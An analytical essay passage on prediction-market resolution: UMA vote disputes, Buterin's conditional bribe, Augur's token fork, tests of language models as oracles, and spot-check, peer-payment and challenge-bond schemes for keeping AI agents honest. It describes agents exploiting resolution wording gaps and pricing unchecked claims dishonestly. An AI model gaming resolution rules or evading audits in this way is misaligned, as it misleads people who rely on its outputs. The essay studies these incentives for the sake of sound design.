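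Three rounds of voting followed. In the first two, more than 92% of the votes supported the answer that he hadn't worn a suit yet. In the third, after the deadline, 93% were for "no", and the market closed on 8 July after $242 million of trading, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Many traders were furious and accused large UMA holders of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied.

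The 93% majority may not reflect what voters thought of the jacket, because they had a reason to agree regardless. In May, UMA had ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Anyone who remembered that ruling could expect the other voters to follow it. Or they may have sincerely thought that similar outfits deserved the same verdict. The payments would produce the same vote either way, so the result can't show which happened.

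More evidence about the jacket wouldn't have helped, because the disagreement was over what counts as a suit. Many of the largest disputes are of this kind:

- In June 2026 a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement was "permanent", as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.
- Traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its own American platform in 2025. They then disagreed over whether opening it to a few testers counted, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).
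- In a market on the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, the organisers declared two players winners, but the contract allowed only one. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives this as a case where the oracle's answer can't match the event.

Polymarket tries to prevent such disputes by publishing clarifications, which it asks UMA's voters to take into account. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications among 185,550 questions. Most came after the question had gone to the oracle but before anyone had proposed an answer. On rare occasions Polymarket has also overruled UMA, even though the vote is supposed to be final.

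### How to bribe a majority for nothing

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a cheap way to corrupt any vote that rewards the majority. Suppose each voter earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise, and the right answer is "true". A briber promises $11 to everyone who votes "false", but only if the majority votes "true". A voter then faces these payments:

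| The voter's choice | Most others vote "true" | Most others vote "false" |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | $10 | $0 |
| "False" | $11, from the briber | $10 |

Voting "false" pays more in both columns, so voters who care only about these payments all vote "false". The majority is then "false", so the condition for the bribe isn't met and the briber pays nothing. The briber only needs enough money to make the promise believable, for example by depositing it with a program that pays out automatically.

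Hiding votes doesn't remove the incentive this bribe creates. UMA argues that hidden votes make bribes unenforceable because the briber can't verify a vote until afterwards. But voters reveal their votes within a day, and the briber's program can then read them and pay whoever has earned the bribe. Hiding votes does make it harder for voters to copy one another.

UMA's other defence is the value of its token. If a false verdict destroyed trust in the system, the tokens would lose value, so large holders have a reason to protect the system's reputation. UMA also calculates how high the token's price must be for corruption to cost more than it could earn, which makes buying a majority of the tokens expensive. But a conditional bribe doesn't require buying any tokens. A small holder's vote has almost no effect on the token's price, so a small holder can take the bribe and hope that the others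 don't.

### Splitting the token

Augur, an older platform, deals with this threat by making dishonest voters lose the tokens they vote with. The second version of its white paper, *Augur*, explains that a market's creator names a reporter, who announces the answer. Holders of Augur's token can overturn that answer by staking enough tokens on a different one. Others can overturn the new answer in the same way, and the stake required grows as the dispute continues. Anyone who staked tokens on the final answer in a successful challenge earns a 40% return on that stake.

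If a single bond reaches 2.5% of all the tokens, the token splits into rival versions, one for each possible answer and one for "invalid". Holders have up to 60 days to convert their tokens into one version, and they can't reverse the conversion. The market pays out according to the version that receives the most tokens.

The design assumes that only the truthful version will keep its value. Nobody would trade on a platform whose reporters had lied, so the false version would earn no fees and become worthless, even if it had attracted the most tokens. A holder who took an $11 bribe to choose the false version would lose every token they had converted, so the briber would have to offer more than the tokens were worth.

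The white paper uses this to calculate how much the tokens need to be worth. Suppose traders have $100 million in unsettled Augur markets and another $50 million in outside markets that copy Augur's results. An attacker who controlled the verdicts could gain at most $150 million. If everyone else chooses the truthful version, the attacker must convert half of all the tokens to win, and those tokens then become worthless. So the attack is unprofitable if all the tokens together are worth more than $300 million, three times the amount in Augur's own markets. The white paper acknowledges that nobody can know how much money is in the outside markets.

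The result depends heavily on the false version losing all its value. If it kept half its value, the attacker would lose half as much, and the tokens would need to be worth $600 million.

The assumption is reasonable for the baseball game, because anyone can look up the score and few people would trade on a platform that wrongly recorded a Dodgers win. In the dispute over Zelensky's jacket, though, both versions might have attracted traders who sincerely believed the other side had lied. Holders would then be predicting one another again, because they would have to guess which version more people would use.

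So Augur is anchored by future traders' ability to recognise a false answer and their willingness to leave because of it. Using this anchor is disruptive, because every other unsettled market on the platform has to wait while the token is splitting. The white paper calls the procedure "the nuclear option".

### AI models as judges

a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, an essay from an investment firm, proposes using a language model as the oracle. Each contract would name a particular model and the exact prompt it will receive, and a blockchain would record both before trading starts. The model owns no tokens and has no bets to protect. Anyone who dislikes the arrangement can refuse to trade.

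Such a judge still depends on its sources, and people can tamper with them. The essay describes a contract about territory in Ukraine that relied on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result.

Tests of AI judges raise the question of what counts as a correct ruling. Wen and colleagues had five models with web access settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, and took each model's majority answer from three attempts. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, 89.6% of the time, while GPT-4o agreed 78.4%.

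These figures measure agreement with UMA, whether or not UMA was right, so a model that decided Zelensky had worn a suit would be marked wrong. Agreement may also be easier than it looks. Before the final ruling on the suit, "yes" was trading at 2%, so a model that found the price could have predicted the verdict without considering the evidence.

Kota measured accuracy against Kalshi's resolutions, which avoids the token vote but still treats one oracle's decisions as the truth. When the study's three models read one another's reasoning before a final vote, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 83.4% for the best vote without discussion.

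The models in the study changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading the others' reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. A net loss of two answers can't explain a gap of seven percentage points, so most of the gap must have been there before the discussion. These counts don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talk others out of correct answers.

The models had to answer "yes" or "no", even when they lacked evidence. One question asked whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would rise above 6,699.99. It did, but the search had found only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no" because nothing confirmed the rise. UMA's experimental AI oracle can instead reply that it is too early to say.

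Kota suggests using the models' agreement to decide when to ask a person:

| How the three models answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agreed, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

An operator that accepted only the first group would have to send the other 52.6% of the questions to people. About twelve errors would remain in the accepted group, and no disagreement would reveal them. Accuracy varied by subject, from 93% on sports to 58% on questions about companies. Where the criteria are ambiguous, some of the apparent errors could be Kalshi's.

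GenLayer, a blockchain project, uses juries of AI models. One model proposes an answer, others vote on whether to accept it, and an appeal brings in a larger jury. The extra jurors would add less if they shared the first jury's mistakes, and a larger jury of similar models could confirm a wrong answer. The majority of Kota's three models was right only 82.9% of the time, compared with about 91% if the models had erred independently.

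### Prices that forecast the ruling

Traders who bet on the oracle's decision can push a price far from the facts. In late May 2026, Strategy, a company with enormous bitcoin holdings, sold 32 bitcoin. A Polymarket contract asked whether it would sell any by 31 May, but the company didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket pointed out that nothing had confirmed the sale before the deadline. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the price of "yes" fell below 1 cent after the dispute went to a vote.

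Strategy reported in its own filing that it had sold bitcoin in time. The price may have been a sensible forecast of the vote, but anyone who read it as the probability that the sale had happened would have been badly misled.

If the oracle never says "yes" to something that didn't happen, the price of "yes" should be

P(the event happens) × P(the oracle says "yes" if it does).

A price of 45 cents could mean that the event has a 50% chance of happening and the oracle would recognise it 90% of the time, or that the event has a 90% chance and the oracle would recognise it only half the time. Traders have no reason to distinguish between these cases, because the contract is worth the same in either case.

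The a16z essay acknowledges that poor resolution gives prices this double meaning. It also argues that an AI judge needs to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can allow for its known weaknesses. Allowing for them protects the traders but makes the price a less reliable guide to the truth for everyone else. If a model were known to reject a certain kind of true claim, well-informed traders would push the price of every such claim towards zero.

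Sometimes the rules themselves cause the gap. In one example from the essay, traders bet on when an American government shutdown would end, under a contract that used a government website as its source. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost their bets.

AI agents may be especially good at exploiting such gaps. The owner of one agent that trades on Manifold says it is doing well, though he isn't sure exactly how. When asked, the agent attributed its success mainly to being "relentlessly literal". It reads the exact wording, the comments, the deadline and the named sources, while people often bet on the general story. For example, it might find a market that gives a bill a 12% chance when the bill hasn't moved for fifteen months and the deadline is six days away.

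A language model's account of its own success is weak evidence, but the strategy is plausible. In the bill example, it makes the price more accurate in every sense. In the shutdown market, it would mean betting on when somebody would update a website, and the more agents did this, the less informative the price would be about when the shutdown ended.

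## How many claims must be checked for the rest to be priced honestly?

Polymarket's voters consider disputes one at a time, after someone objects. An operator that can afford only a few checks could instead draw claims at random, pay experts to examine them properly, and settle only the bets on those claims. Agents that can't tell which claims will be drawn have a reason to price every claim as if someone might check it.

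### One claim in fifty

Suppose the operator checks each claim with probability p. If it divides every score on a checked claim by p and pays nothing on the rest, an agent's expected payment is

p × (score/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = score,

which is what it would expect if the operator checked everything. An agent that cares only about its expected winnings therefore still does best by reporting the probability it believes.

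With full checking, the agent that moved the price of "model A is better than model B" from 0.5 to 0.8 gains $47.0 if the claim is true and loses $91.6 if it is false. When p = 1/50, it gains $2,350 or loses $4,581 if the operator checks the claim, and otherwise gets its stake back. It still expects to gain $19.3 per claim, but the standard deviation of its profit rises from $55 to $415. The agent would have to trade on about 56 times as many unrelated claims to be equally sure of a profit.

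Penalties must grow in the same way. Suppose the maker of model A earns $1 from every inflated price, whether or not someone later checks it. If each inflated price has a one-in-fifty chance of being detected, the penalty for each detection must exceed $50 to deter the maker.

Some agents can't pay such losses. Suppose an agent has $500, and the operator lets it trade without a deposit and collects only what the agent has if it loses. The agent could push the price from 0.5 to 0.99 without any evidence. There is a 1% chance that the operator checks the claim and finds it true, which earns the agent about $3,415, and a 1% chance that the operator checks it and finds it false, which loses the agent only $500. The agent therefore expects to make about $29.

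A deposit that covers the worst case would stop this, but then an agent with good evidence and $500 could move the price only from 50 cents to about 55. An agent that trades on many claims needs less money for each, because it can set gains on some checks against losses on others, as long as its mistakes don't all come at once. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about people paid to label data. Harsh punishments would let an operator make very few checks, but in most real applications the operator can't pay people less than zero.

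In theory, then, there is no minimum share of claims to check, because higher stakes can always make up for fewer checks. But to measure how accurate its prices are, an operator also needs to check a certain number of claims. About 250 random checks on claims priced near 80 cents would usually show, to within 5 percentage points, what share of them are true. The number needed is nearly the same whether the market prices ten thousand such claims or ten million.

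### Bets on whether the news is wrong

Hanson's *News Error Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, proposes a way to raise the stakes without leaving anyone in debt. Traders would bet on whether a particular kind of judge would find a statement in a news story wrong if they examined it. One kind of judge might check a quotation by asking the person quoted or listening to the recording, and another might check a calculation line by line. The first round of judging is quick, and often only sets the date and fee for a closer look. A judge can also rule that a statement can't be judged this way, and traders can bet on that too.

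The judge's fee comes from the traders' holdings, through the same audit lottery as in Hanson's idea futures. At odds of one in fifty, contracts worth $100 become worth either $5,000 or nothing. If the gamble fails, nobody judges the statement, and a new market opens at the old price.

This is a random audit with a different way of paying for it. The table compares the possibilities for the agent that moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8, leaving out the tax:

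| | Operator checks every claim | Operator checks one in fifty and multiplies scores by fifty | Market gambles stakes at one in fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $19.3 | $19.3 | $19.3 |
| Standard deviation | $55 | $415 | $870 |
| Largest possible loss | $91.6 | $4,581 | $91.6 |
| Chance of a loss | 20% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

An agent can never lose more than it stakes on the gamble, so an agent with $500 can use all of its evidence. But the agent loses its stake almost every time. A program that trades on many thousands of claims might tolerate that, though few people would.

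Readers would see the prices as coloured text. Overcoming Bias puts the average error rate of particular statements in the news at 1–2%, so a statement might turn pink if its market price implied more than a 5% chance of being wrong, and red above 25%. A newspaper could show confidence by offering to bet on its own statements at prices just below those thresholds. Hanson doubts that readers will pay for accuracy itself, because newspapers could have offered rewards for proving their stories false at any time in the past few centuries, and very few have. He hopes that readers and publishers will pay for the prestige of seeming to care about accuracy.

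One reader replied that most news is storytelling. A judge can establish who did what and when, but a story also suggests an interpretation of those facts, and no judge can show that an interpretation is false. Hanson's markets would either leave such claims unpriced or price them at the chance that a judge finds an error, which may have little to do with whether the story misleads.

### Many cheap forecasts and a few expensive judgements

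Buterin has proposed something similar for questions too small to attract human traders. In *From prediction markets to info finance*, he treats election betting as the first use of a broader method he calls info finance. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him describing the method as starting from a fact you want to know and then designing a market to elicit it. Sophisticated traders won't analyse a question in detail for a few hundred dollars of profit, but Buterin expects that with AI, even a market with $10 of trading could give reasonably good answers.

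The checks come from what Buterin calls "distilled human judgement". An organisation has a process that it trusts but can rarely afford, such as a professional appraisal. Traders bet on what the process would conclude in each case, and the organisation carries it out in only a few. Buterin had suggested this for social media in 2018. Markets would handle about 99% of posts and human moderators the other 1%, according to the forum post *Curating content with prediction markets*. Someone who tried a version on a Reddit forum described it in a discussion of *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* and foresaw a problem with small stakes. Most bets against posts would be made to remove spam, so nobody would take the other side, but placing the bets would still cost money.

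Kleros, a company that runs online juries, tested distilled judgement in March 2026. Its chief technology officer, Clément Lesaege, was the judge. Traders bet real money on how he would rate sixteen films, as a percentile among all the films he had rated. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* explains that he would watch only five, and that bets on the other eleven would make neither a profit nor a loss. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) gives the results:

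| Film | Why he watched it | Market's final estimate | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Among the three highest estimates | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | Among the three highest estimates | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | Among the three highest estimates | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 54 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

The 113 traders were off by 32 points on average. Kleros points out that this beat a general film-rating site, which was off by 38. But a guess of 50 for every film would have been off by only 22, and ChatGPT, with access to Lesaege's preferences and past ratings, was off by 19. Five films are too few to say much about accuracy, so the trial mainly shows that the software works.

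It also shows how the choice of what to check can distort the results. Kleros attributes the overestimates partly to Lesaege's habit of rating films he liked, which makes a high percentile hard to reach. Checking the films with the three highest estimates would have produced overestimates even without this habit, because the films that traders overrate most tend to end up at the top. The rule also made the checks partly predictable, since traders could watch the leading films as the market neared its close, while a mistake about an unpopular film would matter only if the random draw or Lesaege picked it.

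An operator can check some claims more often than others and still keep the expected payments right if it divides each score by that claim's chance of being checked. For example, it might check 20% of the claims with contradictory prices and 1% of the rest, then multiply their scores by 5 and 100 respectively. Every claim must have some chance of being checked, and any estimate of the market's overall accuracy must correct for the different checking rates.

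### Does it help to compare agents with one another as well?

An operator that checks a few claims could still pay agents for matching their peers on the others. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that, for a large class of schemes, these payments don't reduce the number of checks the operator needs and can increase it.

The motivating example is students marking one another's essays. A student can put effort into reading an essay carefully, or glance at its length and formatting with no effort. In the model, everyone who glances sees exactly the same thing. In the simplest case, what they see is unrelated to the essay's quality.

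Suppose half the claims are true, and an agent can run the usual 80% accurate test for 3 cents. It can also count the words in the claim for free and answer "true" if the number is even. The operator pays $1 for each answer that matches the operator's own check of the claim.

With plain spot checks, the operator pays a fixed amount on unchecked claims. An agent that runs the test matches a check 80% of the time, and one that counts words matches 50% of the time. Running the test therefore earns an average of 30 cents more on a checked claim, which covers its cost if the operator checks more than 10% of claims, whatever the other agents do.

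Now suppose the operator pays $1 on unchecked claims when an agent matches a peer. Honest testing is stable even without checks, but so is counting words. Agents who all count words always match, while honest agents match only 68% of the time. If the operator checks 10% of claims, word-counters earn 95 cents on average and honest agents earn 66. Honest testing earns the group more only if the operator checks more than 56% of claims, and a single agent gains by abandoning the word count only if it checks more than 66%.

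The general theorem covers any scheme in which agents would do better by all using the free signal if testing were free and no claims were checked. Such a scheme needs at least as many checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as plain spot checks need to make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues show that, under conditions they consider natural, the theorem applies to every peer-payment scheme they knew of that works with as few as three agents and doesn't require the operator to know how the evidence is distributed.

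Xu and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute how much follows from it. The theorem assumes a fixed reward for matching a check. If the operator in the example raised that reward to $10, plain spot checks would work with just over 1% of claims checked, and the scheme with peer payments would need about 11% instead of 56%. The theorem also assumes that payments add up claim by claim, which rules out tournaments that pay agents by rank. Tournaments can often motivate the same effort for less money.

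Their third objection concerns the shared free signal. In their simulations, agents who made no effort guessed independently, so skipping the work didn't help them agree. The simulations also assumed that agents honestly report whatever they see. Fifty agents each answered 50 of 500 questions. At a moderately high level of effort, paying for simple matches motivated agents better than checking 60% of the questions would have. Peer payments worked much worse when everyone made little effort, because each agent's score then depended on its peers' noisy answers.

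Xu and colleagues concede that shared signals that are easy to observe are common in practice. For example, someone who labels a language model's answers can judge far more easily whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. The pessimistic assumption is therefore safer for a reality market, where many agents may run on similar models and notice the same superficial features.

A scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015), described by Gao and colleagues, may still offer a way to combine the two methods. It arranges agents in layers. The operator checks only the top layer, and pays every other agent for agreeing with an agent in the layer above. In the example, the checks keep the top layer honest. An agent in the second layer then matches an honest answer 68% of the time by testing and 50% by counting words, so it should test too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower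 layer. If each agent serves as the reference for ten others, ten checked agents could keep 100 honest, and those could keep another 1,000 honest. The incentive doesn't weaken in lower layers, because every agent tests the claim itself instead of vouching for the agent above. But each agent has to know its layer and trust that the layers above are honest.

### Letting challengers choose what to check

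Random checks waste money on claims that nobody doubts. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, a protocol for checking the work of AI agents, leave the choice to anyone who thinks they can find a mistake. As on Polymarket, an agent posts a bond with its answer. A challenger who proves the answer wrong wins the bond, which has to satisfy

B > F/P,

where F is the cost of a challenge and P is the probability that the answer is wrong. If a challenge costs $20 and 10% of answers are wrong, the bond must exceed $200, because a challenger then expects to win more than 0.1 × $200 = $20.

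Many systems also make challengers post a bond to discourage frivolous objections. If the challenger forfeits $100 when the answer is right, it expects to lose another 0.9 × $100 = $90, and the original bond has to exceed $1,100.

The condition is harder to meet when agents are usually honest. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the bond must exceed $2,000 even if the challenger posts no bond. Otherwise, nobody has a reason to check answers, and an occasional lie becomes safe. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate whether or not they expect a profit, which in effect reintroduces audits.

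The formula also leaves out how much an agent can gain by lying. Shi and Joo argue that if challenges are profitable, an agent has no rational incentive to cheat. But an agent that could earn $10,000 from a false price would risk a $250 bond. The bond deters lying only if its size multiplied by the chance of losing it exceeds the profit from the lie, however little a challenge costs.

A challenger wins the bond only if a verifier rules in its favour. Suppose the challenger knows that a claim is false, but the verifiers share a popular misconception and will rule for the challenger only 5% of the time. Challenging a $250 bond then wins $12.50 on average and costs $20, so the challenger doesn't challenge the claim, and it stands. The protocol lets people challenge each ruling before a new verifier until nobody objects, but each new challenge is worth making only if that verifier or a later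 one is likely to get the answer right.

Shi and Joo partly address this. They restrict the protocol to tasks where someone can demonstrate a mistake at a reasonable cost, and warn that verifiers must not share beliefs that hide errors. Disputes can also move to a "higher-security layer" when local verifiers reach their limits. That layer is the final adjudicator, which UMA's bonds and votes also rely on. It could be a program that runs a test, which would settle the dispute reliably, or another group of voters, whose judgment would also need checking.

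In the online discussion of *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, one participant described a betting game in which a human judge has the final say. Players take turns betting on "yes" and "no", doubling the deposit each time. If one side gives up, the other takes its money. Once a deposit passes 1,000 tokens, which takes ten doublings from a single token, a randomly chosen human judge decides for a fee of 100 tokens. In another discussion, *Prediction markets and a reputation system in place of editorial review*, one participant argues that every such system has some "higher power" to rescue it from a bad consensus, and doubts that Kleros's juries avoid an endless regress, because their higher power seems to be just another jury.

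### Claims that can never be drawn

Every calculation with p assumes that agents can't tell which claims the operator will check. An agent that can recognise the one claim in fifty will price it carefully and price the other forty-nine however it likes. Kleros drew its random film with a number from a future block of the Ethereum blockchain, which is a reasonable way to keep a draw secret until trading ends. But an agent may still be able to tell from a claim's wording whether it will be checked. An auditor could check "Model A scores higher on these two thousand questions", but probably not "model A is the better lawyer".

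For the second claim, p is zero, and no multiplier can make up for that. The operator can pay only for claims it might check, so an agent that can tell which claims will never be checked has no financial reason to be honest about them.

The audit also has to be accurate. If an auditor makes random mistakes on 10% of claims, an agent that believes a claim with probability 0.8 expects a verdict of "true" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and does best by reporting 0.74. An operator that knows the error rate can work back to 0.8. If the auditor instead makes the same mistakes as the agents, their prices will match its verdicts and look accurate even where both are wrong. Lesaege's ratings avoided this problem because the traders were predicting his own opinion, which he was unlikely to misjudge.

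Even with sound audits, a good record on checkable claims is only indirect evidence about claims that can't be checked. An agent might be very accurate about what a tenancy statute requires but favour whichever model writes more confidently when asked which is the better lawyer. Checking its answers about statutes would not reveal this bias, however many were checked.
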